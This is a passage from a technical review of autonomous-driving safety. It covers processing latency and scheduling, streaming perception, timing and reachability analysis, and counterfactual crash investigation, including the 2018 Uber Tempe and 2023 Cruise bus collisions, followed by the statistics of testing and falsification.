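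Passing messages between programs also takes time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports measurements from a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the vehicle's perception software, communication took about as long as detection and tracking. Faster message passing would save an average of 232 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 7 m, although the 232 ms is partly an estimate.

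The delay also depends on the order in which the computer runs its programs. Autoware uses ROS 2, a software framework for robots, in which short pieces of code called callbacks run when a timer fires or a message arrives. In one set of measurements in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), giving message callbacks priority over timer callbacks lengthened the end-to-end latency because data sat waiting for the timers. Better scheduling can shorten the delay without a faster computer. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that its scheduling method cut the longest delay between the lidar and the program that estimates collisions by 63 per cent, to under 25 ms, in a simulated version of Autoware.

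### Busy scenes take longer

Inference time also depends on what is on the road. A lidar detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, then compares them to remove duplicates. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured processing delays in Autoware and in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor (GPU). When they played nuScenes recordings to Apollo, camera detection took 8 ms on average, fusion 4 ms and lidar detection 116 ms. The recordings contain a lidar scan every 50 ms. Apollo processes only the newest scan waiting and discards the rest, so it dropped 52.7 per cent of the scans. Lidar detection was also too slow on average for Apollo's usual rate of one scan every 100 ms. Autoware averaged 128 ms in simulated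 traffic.

A straight-line fit to the Apollo measurements gives a lidar detection time of about $100.8 + 0.79n$ milliseconds for $n$ detected objects. Going from 10 objects to 60 adds about 40 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 1.2 m. The estimate is least certain for crowded scenes, because fewer than 0.3 per cent of the scans contained more than 50 detections.

Pham and colleagues then built a tool that edits lidar recordings to make detection slower. It adds stray points beside vehicles, inserts copies of vehicles or moves vehicles closer together. The largest increase in average latency was 11.5 ms, when they added vehicles to the input of CenterPoint, the type of detector Autoware uses. The same change had almost no effect on PointPillars, the type Apollo uses, but PointPillars was more sensitive to stray points. Most of the effects were small, and a car moving at 30 m/s travels only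 about 35 cm in 11.5 ms.

Dropped frames can be more harmful than the added delay itself. In a simulated test, Autoware took 30 seconds to drive 60 m and change lane. When Pham and colleagues added four cars to the adjacent lane, the share of scans that took over 100 ms rose from 13.8 to 23 per cent, and the vehicle stopped and never moved again. They traced the stop to the tracking program, which deletes an object after more than a second without a detection. When the object reappeared, it had no history, so the software predicted its path badly. The planner then had to keep replanning, which used even more computing time.

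This demonstration is weaker evidence than the latency measurements because the four cars changed the traffic as well as the computing load. Only a repeat with the same cars and a faster computer would separate the two effects. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it shows how a system can lose an object that its detector can find.

### Controllers trained without delay

The choice of controller affects latency far more than the number of objects does. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues timed a range of published controllers on the same GPU. DiffusionDrive took 85 ms to produce a plan. DriveVA, which predicts future video along with the path, took 947 ms. DriveVA scores higher on NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths on recorded scenes, with 91.2 against 88.1. But a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 26 m in the additional 862 ms.

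Controllers that write out their reasoning before they plan can be even slower. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports an average of 3.46 s on a data-centre GPU, and the time varies, probably partly with the length of the text. A vehicle at 30 m/s covers 104 m in 3.46 s, so it would hit the stationary car 90 m ahead before the controller finished its first plan.

Scores on recorded data do not reflect this delay. Many closed-loop simulators also leave it out by pausing the simulated world while the controller computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) instead advances the simulation by the measured inference time. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) adds a delay by continuing to apply the old command for a set time after the controller has computed a new one.

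A controller trained without delay learns which action suits the state shown in the current image, but by the time a late command takes effect, that state has changed. If the gap to a braking car is closing at 10 m/s, a command that arrives 500 ms late was chosen for a gap 5 m longer than the real one. In steering, late commands can keep correcting an error after it is gone, so the vehicle swings from side to side.

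Huang and colleagues measured how delay affects SimLingo, a leading controller on the closed-loop simulation benchmark Bench2Drive. SimLingo collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes when they set a deadline shorter than its inference time.

They also tried several controllers on a full-size vehicle. The two with the highest benchmark scores were too slow to meet the latency requirement, and neither completed a trip. They selected another controller, which passed four of five trips. The requirement applied to the 95th percentile of the time from the newest camera frame to the finished plan, so one plan in 20 could exceed the limit. It also excluded the wait for a frame and the time the brakes need, which together account for up to 200 of the 430 ms in the chain above.

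More training data cannot remove a delay. Huang and colleagues argue that a retrained controller can learn to extrapolate whatever is predictable, but it still acts on old observations. Developers can make this extrapolation easier by also giving the controller, as input, the commands it has issued but the vehicle has not yet carried out. With a delay of 430 ms and a new command every 100 ms, up to five commands are pending at once. This works best when the delay is known and constant.

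If the vehicle repeats its last command while it waits for a new plan, small errors build up. It can correct them if it instead follows its last planned path and keeps checking its own position and speed, but neither method responds to a car that has come into view since the last plan.

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by splitting the work between two GPUs. A large network updates its representation of the scene once a second, and each update takes 942 ms. A smaller network combines the latest completed update with current camera images and plans a path about every 100 ms. Because the update can be up to 1.9 s old when the smaller network uses it, *SWIFT* trains the large network to anticipate the next 2 s. The latest update may not include a car that has just appeared from behind a van, so a timely response depends on the smaller network. That network takes 110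 ms to produce each plan, slightly longer than the 100 ms allotted.

### Scoring a detector on the world as it is now

An ordinary detection score compares the detector's output with the image it processed, however long the processing took. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed a test that instead compares the latest available output at every instant with the true positions at that instant. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives the example of a slow detector that skips the second frame and has its result for the first scored against the third.

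This measure, called streaming accuracy, penalises both errors and delay, so the best detector falls between the most accurate and the fastest. It also led to the finding that a detector can sometimes reduce latency by waiting briefly before it processes another frame. Suppose frames arrive every 100 ms and detection takes 180 ms. When the detector finishes its first frame, the newest one is already 80 ms old, so a result based on it will be 260 ms old when it arrives. If the detector waits 20 ms for a fresh frame, the result will be only 180 ms old. Over a long run, waiting each time reduces the average age of the latest result from 310 ms to 280 ms.

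Later detectors were designed to compensate for the delay by forecasting. The 2022 detector predicts where objects will be in the next frame, but *DaDe* (2022) points out that this fails if processing takes longer than one frame. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) argues against tuning a detector for average streaming accuracy, because the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the scene.

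Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, extended the test to three-dimensional detection with irregular delays. They note that a result can be up to two processing times old, because it is already one processing time old when it arrives and remains the latest until the next one is ready. StreamPETR, an existing detector, had a mean average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, of 0.391 on a desktop GPU at 26 frames a second. This fell to 0.299 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, at 2.1 frames a second.

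Their own detector forecasts each object's path and uses the forecast to update the object's position until the next result arrives. It scored 0.353 on the Jetson at 1.8 frames a second. In a comparison of ways to compensate for the delay, assuming that every object keeps its speed scored 0.331, almost matching the 0.334 from software that sped the network up to 3.4 frames a second.

Forecasting therefore recovers much of the lost accuracy, but mostly for objects the detector has already found and that move predictably. If a car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed is wrong by 1 m in position and 4 m/s in speed after half a second. A forecast cannot include the stationary car if the van hid it in all the earlier frames. At 1.8 frames a second, a result can be 1.1 s out of date, and a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 33 m in that time. Streaming accuracy averages these cases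 with many easier ones, so a good score does not mean the vehicle can respond to a sudden obstacle in time.

### Proving that the response arrives in time

Measurements can reveal a slow response but cannot rule out a slower one. Timing analysis tries to calculate an upper limit. It starts with the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given computer when nothing interrupts it. Response-time analysis then adds the interruptions. If a program needs a time $C$, and each higher-priority program $j$ on the same processor runs every $T_j$ and takes $C_j$, the longest response time $R$ satisfies:

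$$R = C + \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

The brackets round the number of interruptions up to a whole number. Suppose the planner needs 50 ms, and a localisation program, which estimates the vehicle's position, interrupts it for 5 ms every 20 ms. Three interruptions occur in the first 50 ms and lengthen the response to 65 ms. A fourth occurs in the added time and lengthens it to 70 ms. The planner finishes before a fifth interruption, so its response time is 70 ms.

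When programs in a chain are not synchronised, a simple upper limit on the total delay is the sum of every program's period and longest response time. With the earlier figures, this gives (100 + 80) + (100 + 50) + 100 = 430 ms, including actuation. Counting the interruptions to the planner raises the limit to 450 ms. Any proof that a highway controller is safe given a maximum reaction time depends on such a limit.

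In practice, such limits are hard to establish for driving software. Yano and Azumi (2026) explain why in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, using Autoware as their example. Autoware's localisation software has a deadline of 20 ms, a timer triggers object detection and tracking every 100 ms, and another triggers control every 30 ms. Some callbacks run on timers, some run when a message arrives, and others wait for several messages with matching timestamps.

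The computer schedules individual callbacks, but the safety requirement applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, which can be too slow even if every callback meets its deadline. Meeting deadlines also does not guarantee that data from different sensors describe the same moment. If the camera and lidar data are 50 ms apart, a car crossing at 20 m/s appears in two places 1 m apart. Existing analyses handle some of these requirements separately or in pairs, but Yano and Azumi find none that covers them all. Most analyses also model only the main processor, although driving software depends heavily on GPUs, memory and communication.

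Execution times are the hardest part to model. A guaranteed upper bound may be too long to be useful for design, and the longest measured time plus a margin may still be shorter than the true maximum. One alternative is to calculate the probability that a program exceeds a given time. If that probability is one in a million per run, a program that runs ten times a second will exceed the time about once every 28 hours of driving.

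Yano and Azumi argue that such a probability should not include the effect of the scene. In a crowded street, every frame takes longer to process, so an analysis that treats delays as independent would underestimate the chance of several in a row. They propose calculating the scene's effect directly and using probability only for the variation that remains. The straight line from the Apollo measurements is a simple example of calculating the scene's effect. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

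### How many late responses a vehicle can tolerate

If developers cannot rule out every missed deadline, they can try to show that the vehicle stays safe despite a limited number of misses. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe two kinds of limit. One requires a program to meet at least $m$ of any $k$ consecutive deadlines. The other sets a maximum number of misses in a row.

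Missing the deadline for a new command may matter far more during a manoeuvre than in steady driving. On an empty road, the next command is nearly the same as the last, so repeating the last one does little harm. If the miss delays the start of braking by 100 ms at 30 m/s, the vehicle travels 3 m further before it starts to slow. Once the vehicle is braking, repeating the last command keeps the brakes on, but sending a zero command releases them. At 15 m/s, releasing them for 100 ms adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance.

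The number of tolerable misses therefore depends on the state. In the running example, the longest delay of 430 ms leaves 2.1 m to spare, so even one 100 ms miss before braking would cause a collision. If the stationary car had come into view at 100 m, the vehicle could have missed it up to four times and still stopped in time.

Xu and colleagues use reachability analysis to calculate how missed deadlines affect a system's path. From the possible starting states, they compute where the system could be after one step if it meets the deadline and if it misses, then repeat this for every allowed sequence of met and missed deadlines. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so they track them exactly for a short period, enclose the results in a simpler, larger set and continue from there. That set is certain to contain every possible path, so the resulting limit is safe but may be stricter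 than necessary.

Xu and colleagues analyze a model racing car that computes a steering command every 20 ms and sends a zero command when it misses that deadline. They consider the car safe if it deviates from its ideal path by at most 0.01 in the model's units. If it never misses more than one deadline in a row, they prove that the deviation stays within 0.0070. If it can miss two in a row, the limit they can prove rises to 0.0169, which is too large to show that the car is safe. The system is stable in both cases, meaning that the car eventually returns to its path, so a check for stability alone would not have revealed the problem.

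The example uses a linear approximation of a car driving nearly straight, with a simple steering formula instead of a neural network. It also assumes that the limit on consecutive misses holds. In the recordings that Pham and colleagues edited, the estimated losses never exceeded two scans in a row, but in their simulation of Autoware, the tracker lost objects for more than a second.

Average latency is a poor guide to such runs, because the median can improve while the slowest responses get slower. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a scheduler that often skips a driving model's inference and reuses its earlier output. With *AutoMoT* (2026), a controller that combines slow reasoning with fast planning, the scheduler cut the median latency from 171 to 107 ms. But the mean rose from 139 to 155 ms, and the slowest tenth of responses became slower, partly because of periodic updates from a large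 vision-language model.

A miss rate averaged over all driving also does not show when the misses occur. Suppose a system misses 1 per cent of its deadlines, all of them in the busiest 5 per cent of driving. In those scenes, it misses one deadline in five. A vehicle is most likely to have to brake or swerve in busy scenes, so the ability to tolerate misses in steady driving may offer little protection. A timing requirement should therefore limit the number of consecutive misses in the most crowded scenes the vehicle may encounter, with all its other software running.

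## How is a failure traced to the scenario and state that caused it?

A recording of a crash may show that the ego vehicle braked late without showing whether the detector, the computer or the planner was responsible. Investigators align the logs in time, work out when the collision was last avoidable, and replay the event in simulation with one thing changed. This counterfactual replay can show which changes would have prevented that crash. There are often several, and they don't necessarily help predict the next crash.

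### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

Aligning the logs takes care because each program in a driving system publishes results at its own rate. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) divides recordings from Apollo into frames of 0.08 s. If a program publishes nothing during a frame, the tool copies that program's last message into the frame. This makes an old detection look current, so an investigator also needs to know when the sensor captured the data.

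Times reported by people are much less precise. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied incidents involving Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. Staff often write the incident ticket after the truck has stopped, so its timestamp can be several minutes later than the fault. The analysis needs a window of a few seconds, so the researchers' software searches the log for the last normal moment and the first error.

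The last avoidable state is the last one from which some permitted response would still have prevented the collision. To find it, an investigator works backward from the impact and calculates at each instant whether the vehicle could still have stopped or steered clear. In the running example, the last avoidable state is at a gap of 75 m if the vehicle immediately brakes at 6 m/s², or 56 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². After that point, the controller's actions affect only the severity of the crash.

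Sun and colleagues describe a crash in which Apollo overtook one car at a junction after wrongly predicting the path of another. By the time it predicted the second car's path correctly and decided to yield, it was less than 14 m away and travelling at 39 km/h. With the running example's reaction time and braking, it would have needed 15 m to stop. The decision to yield was correct but came too late, so the investigator has to look for an earlier error.

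Now suppose the ego vehicle in the motorway event hits the stationary car at 37 km/h. The log shows that the detector found the car 0.3 s late, processing took 0.4 s and the brakes took 0.1 s to act. The investigator replays the event with one change at a time:

| Change | Total response time | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 s | 6 m/s² | hits the car at 37 km/h |
| Perfect detection | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | stops at the car |
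| No processing delay | 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | stops 3 m short |
| Harder braking | 0.8 s | 7 m/s² | stops 1.7 m short |

Each change prevents the crash, so the replay alone cannot identify a single cause. An investigator can narrow the possibilities by comparing each stage with its requirement. If the design allowed 0.4 s for processing but no time for late detection, the detector failed to meet its requirement.

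Sometimes correcting a single fault does not prevent the crash in replay. For example, the other car is 90 m away, the detector is 0.6 s late, and the controller brakes at only 5 m/s². Perfect detection alone gives a stopping distance of 105 m, and braking at 6 m/s² alone gives 108 m, so the vehicle crashes in both replays. An investigator who tried only single changes would wrongly rule out both faults as causes.

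The replay has to run in a closed loop and reproduce the original crash before anyone changes anything. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROCAS* that two runs with the same set-up can differ, so one crash-free replay may be due to chance. Recorded traffic does not react, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier in the replay than it did on the road, a recorded car behind may run into it where a real driver would have slowed.

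### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software classified her as a vehicle part of the time, and the same errors could affect its response to a car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data, and the timeline below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

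| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
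| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, from about 107 m away. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay still. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would continue along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

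The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact, but then withheld braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² each second. After the delay, it could no longer prevent the collision within those limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator had been looking down, with a video streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

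The last moment at which the crash could have been avoided depends on which response the investigator assumes. Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed 21 m to stop from 71 km/h, so full braking had to begin about 1.1 s before the actual time of impact. Under the software's own braking limits, braking had to begin just over 2 s before. The software therefore recognised the emergency about a second too late for the braking it was allowed to use. NTSB puts an attentive operator's deadline at about 2 s before impact, even with full braking. It appears to have used the 2.1 s the SUV takes to stop, although the SUV covers its stopping distance in about half that time at its original speed.

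Replays and simple calculations give the following results for different changes. The first three rows are calculations from the recorded speeds.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No one-second delay, same braking limits | hits her at about 50–55 km/h |
| Same delay, then full braking at 0.92 g | hits her at about 58 km/h |
| No delay and full braking | stops less than 2 m short, if the brakes act instantly |
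| Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on | avoids her in 17 of 20 simulated variations and hits her at under 16 km/h in the rest |
| Uber's software of September 2018 | brakes more than 4 s before the original impact and avoids her |

If investigators had changed only the delay or only the braking limits, neither would have looked decisive. The calculations are somewhat pessimistic because they assume the pedestrian stays in the SUV's path. In Volvo's simulation, slowing the SUV often gave her time to walk clear, but Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber's simulation changed the prediction, tracking and braking together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

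The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An engineer repairing the software might instead name the lost tracking history. These answers are compatible because the NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, including by changing how companies test, while the engineer has to decide which code to change.

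Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and let deceleration build up four times as fast. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put two operators in each vehicle.

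### Cruise's collision with an articulated bus, 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the crash to a prediction error. The software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software wrongly inferred that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The bus was in fact slowing down, so the car braked too late.

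The car hit a part of the bus that was in plain view, so a better detector might not have helped. The impact speed was about 16 km/h, according to The Robot Report. If the bus had almost stopped and the car was braking at 6 m/s², another 1.7 m of braking distance would have been enough to avoid the collision.

Cruise attributed the failure to a combination of three conditions: the software first detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Without any one of these, the collision would probably not have happened. A software update on 12 January had introduced the fault, so replaying the encounter with the previous version could also be useful.

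Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the bus collision, and its recall covered 300 units. The company determined that the same scenario would not cause another collision. Correctly diagnosing that collision did not make the rest of the software safe, however. That November, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered a different part of the software, the collision detection subsystem, in 950 units.

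### Reducing and grouping failures

Automated tests can produce hundreds of failures, far more than engineers can investigate by hand. Engineers can save time by reducing each failing scenario to the parts needed to cause the crash. A program removes one road user or shortens the scenario, runs the test again, and keeps the change if the vehicle still crashes. In the motorway event, the vehicle might still crash without the traffic in the next lane, so the program would leave that traffic out. If removing the van lets the controller detect the stationary car in time, the program puts the van back.

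Reduction can also remove the cause by accident. A crash caused by processing delays in a busy scene may disappear when the program removes vehicles, even ones far from the ego vehicle's path. The program should therefore preserve the original delays when it tests changes to the traffic.

Sun and colleagues shorten the recording instead of simplifying the traffic. Their tool removes the parts irrelevant to the accident. It shortened 110 Apollo recordings by 62 per cent, and cut the recording of the junction crash described above from 17 s to 4 s.

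Clustering groups failures by measurable features, such as the closing speed, the time of first detection and the start of braking, so that engineers don't mistake variations of one failure for different failures. Feng and colleagues sorted 144 accidents from earlier simulation studies into 12 types, based on the vehicle's behaviour, the consequences and the driving situation, and three of those types accounted for 116 accidents. Different types can have the same cause, however. In LAV, a research driving system, the researchers traced two types of unnecessary emergency stop to the same braking threshold.

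A program can also learn a rule that separates failing states from safe ones. A decision tree, for example, repeatedly splits the test results on one quantity at a time. For the motorway event, the resulting rule might be that the vehicle crashes when its speed is above 28 m/s and the first detection is closer than 85 m. Cruise's three conditions are the same kind of rule, but written by people. Such a rule is easy to test because it predicts the outcome of new scenarios on either side of its boundary. But it may just reflect which scenarios the search tried. If the search tried only stationary cars, the rule cannot show whether the other car's speed matters.

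### Tools that look for the cause

*ROCAS* automates counterfactual replay in two rounds. The first keeps the software the same and searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, such as a different position for another car. The second keeps the scene the same and searches for the smallest change to the software's settings that prevents it. The ego vehicle must follow nearly the same path until shortly before the accident, because otherwise leaving it parked would count as a solution.

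Apollo has 1,114 settings, so Feng and colleagues narrow the search between the two rounds. They compare the messages from the original run with those from the accident-free one and find the module whose output diverged first. In the second round, they change only that module's settings. This reduces the number of settings to search by an average of 85.8 per cent across the four main modules, and by 80 per cent for planning, which caused half the accident types. Without this step, the search found no answer in 12 hours.

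In one type of accident, Apollo hit a slow car because it treated the car as stationary. The car was moving at 0.98 m/s, just below Apollo's threshold of 0.99 m/s for a moving object. The search prevented the crash either by raising the car's speed to 1.2 m/s or by lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s. Even with the lower threshold, Apollo would treat a car moving at 0.4 m/s as stationary.

For two of the 12 types, Feng and colleagues found no setting that prevented the accident, because the software lacked the necessary functions. A search limited to settings cannot identify a missing function as the cause.

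*ACAV* looks for causes in the recording without rerunning the scenario. It checks the predictions and plans in each safety-critical frame, and it found at least one contributing event in 103 of the 110 recordings (93.6 per cent). It also made 103 reports that the vehicle was out of control. If that is one report per recording, this event appeared in every accident the tool explained, so it does little to distinguish one accident from another. A test with deliberately inserted faults provides better evidence, because the researchers knew the true cause. The tool correctly identified causal events in 96.4 per cent of accidents triggered by prediction faults and 85.7 per cent of those triggered by planning faults.

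More recent tools use language models to trace a failure to the code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool developed for Apollo that starts from a time-aligned recording. HINT tests possible explanations against the recorded messages to separate the original fault from its effects in other modules. It then compares what the design documents require with what the code does. In tests on real bugs, it ranked the faulty class, a unit of code, among its top five candidates 77.8 per cent of the time.

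Finding the faulty code is easier than explaining the failure. Seegers and colleagues had several language-model agents independently analyse 12 past truck incidents. Only one agent saw any cause suggested by the person who reported the incident, so that a wrong guess would not mislead the others. The faulty file was among the system's top three explanations in 10 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent. But one human expert accepted a top-three explanation in 9 incidents, and another in only 4. Because the sample is small and the experts disagreed so much, the results are weak evidence that such a system can reliably explain a failure.

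### Working backwards from the collision

All these methods begin with a failure that has already happened. Backward reachability instead begins with the set of collision states and computes every state from which the controller will end up there. Let $x$ be a state, $\pi(x)$ the controller's action in that state, and $f$ the model that gives the next state. Let $\ell(x)$ be the gap to the other vehicle, which is zero or negative in a collision. The smallest gap that the vehicle will ever reach from $x$ is then:

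$$V(x) = \min\big(\ell(x),\; V(f(x, \pi(x)))\big)$$

The computation starts with $V(x) = \ell(x)$ for every state and applies the formula repeatedly, extending the prediction by one time step each time. States where $V(x)$ is zero or less lead to a collision.

Consider again a controller that responds to a stationary car only when the time to collision falls to 2 s, with the running example's reaction time and braking. At speed $v$, it responds at a gap of $2v$ but needs $0.5v + v^2/12$ to stop, so it crashes from every starting gap at speeds above 18 m/s (65 km/h). A second computation replaces the controller's action with the best available one to find the states in which a crash is unavoidable. At 30 m/s, no controller with this reaction time and braking could stop from 80 m away. From 120 m, a better controller could stop but this one would crash, so that state deserves investigation.

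Chakraborty and Bansal applied this method to camera-based controllers in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). For each state on a grid, a simulator produces the image the camera would record, and the controller outputs an action based on it. The researchers use those actions to compute the failing states, then examine the corresponding images for features that might explain the failures. They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft and an indoor robot. The method can reveal a series of small errors that lead to a failure even though no single action looks dangerous.

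The grid limits how much of a traffic situation the method can cover. With 100 values for each quantity, a state described by gap and speed requires 10,000 images. Adding the other car's speed and sideways position brings the total to 100 million, which would take almost four months at ten images a second. The result is also approximate, because the computation estimates what happens between grid points, and it applies only to the simulated scene, so a change in lighting requires new images.

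### End-to-end controllers and new crashes

Chakraborty and Bansal's method doesn't need a list of detected objects, but most root-cause tools rely on messages between modules. For an end-to-end controller, Feng and colleagues can identify the object that triggered the accident but not the faulty part of the software. *CorrectAD* (2025) instead uses a model to judge, from video of the crash and the controller's planned path, whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. The model's answer is a hypothesis, which engineers can test by changing that factor and replaying the scenario.

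They can also erase the stationary car from the camera images and run the controller again. If its plan stays the same, the car had no effect on the plan. The test doesn't show whether the controller failed to detect the car or represented it internally but didn't use that information. Replaying the drive also can't show what went wrong in training, such as a lack of examples with stationary cars.

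A change that prevents the original crash may cause another. LAV sometimes stopped in the road because it responded to a traffic light meant for another direction. Feng and colleagues prevented this by raising its braking threshold from a probability of 0.10 to 0.90. With that setting, the vehicle could drive through a red light meant for it if its network gave braking a probability of 0.8. They found higher success rates on 200 test cases, but they had made these by slightly altering the original accidents, so the tests are unlikely to include red lights that the vehicle used to stop for and might now run.

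## How well does testing find these failures?

Developers run tests to provoke failures before a controller drives on public roads. If no test ends in a crash, what they can conclude depends mainly on how many trials they ran.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on $p$ with 95 per cent confidence:

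$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 passes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a network's failure rate is still about 0.3 per cent, so a network can easily pass 1,000 tests and then fail formal verification. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million at the same confidence level, developers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

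Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. The relative error of an estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $n$ is the number of trials and $p$ is the failure rate. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million trials if the failure rate is one in a million. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any given moment between one in a billion and one in a million, and concludes that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates.

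*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) illustrates why a failure rate as low as one in a million matters. In its worst case, decision-making software with a failure rate of one in 100,000 had more than a 3 per cent chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation. In an experiment with a rate of one in a million, the chance was well below 1 per cent.

The bound applies only to the version that developers tested, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in scenarios unrelated to the fault being fixed. Retraining SparseDrive on emergencies, for example, made it crash less but follow ordinary paths less accurately. Developers can rerun the old trials on the new version, but if they used those trials to design the update, passing them is weaker evidence than passing new ones.

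The bound also assumes that traffic stays the same. Suppose a controller hits 1 per cent of the motorcycles that cut in closely, and one trial in 10,000 includes such a cut-in. Its failure rate is then one in a million, and it has a 5 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a crash. In a city where one trial in 100 includes such a cut-in, its failure rate is 100 times as high. The three million trials included only about 300 of these cut-ins, so the bound on the crash rate per cut-in was 1 per cent.

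Trials may not be independent, either. Three million small variations on 1,000 recordings contain much less information than three million separate encounters.

Statistical model checking uses the same kind of inference for formally stated requirements. A program runs many random simulations and counts how often the requirement holds. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) apply this method to highway driving under disturbances and discuss how to use it on controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

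### Catalogues and sweeps

Random trials consist mostly of uneventful driving, so scenario-based testing concentrates on situations likely to cause trouble. In the simplest version, engineers choose scenarios from a fixed catalogue, set the speeds and gaps, run the controller and record whether it passes. The international standard ISO 34502 defines 24 critical highway scenarios, 21 of them with two vehicles, as Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynasto*. A catalogue makes it easy to compare software versions. But developers can tune a controller to pass it, and passing at one speed and gap is weak evidence that the controller will pass at others.

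A parameter sweep tests combinations of values for several quantities. For the motorway event, engineers could vary the ego vehicle's speed, the distance at which the stationary car appears, the car's sideways position, its colour and the light. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 100,000 runs. With 11 quantities, it would take 100 billion. A sweep can also miss a failure that occurs only between the tested values. If the controller fails only when the car appears between 91 and 94 m away, a sweep in steps of 5 m could test 90 m and 95 m without detecting the failure.

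Random sampling works better when many quantities vary. If failures make up 1 per cent of the possible scenarios, 300 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many quantities there are. If failures make up one part in a million, the same chance requires about three million runs.

### Following the margin of safety

Falsification reduces the number of runs by using information from passed tests. Instead of recording only pass or fail, the program calculates a numerical margin of safety, often called robustness. For the requirement that the gap $d(t)$ to another vehicle always stays above a minimum $d_{\min}$, the margin is:

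$$m = \min_t \big(d(t) - d_{\min}\big)$$

A negative margin means the controller broke the requirement. Engineers can write more complicated requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. To calculate the margin, the program takes the minimum over time for "always" and the maximum for "eventually".

The program starts with a few scenarios and calculates their margins. An optimiser then changes the scenarios with the smallest margins and runs them again, until a margin becomes negative or time runs out. In the running example, the ego vehicle stops 20 m short of a car that appears at 110 m and 10 m short of one that appears at 100 m, so the search tries shorter distances. If it can also delay the sensor data, each 0.1 s of delay reduces the margin by 3 m.

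Using the margin to guide the search works well when the margin shrinks gradually as scenarios get closer to a failure, but learned perception can fail abruptly. A controller might stop 10 m short of every vehicle except a white trailer at one angle. All the nearby scenarios then have the same margin, so it can't guide the search to the failure.

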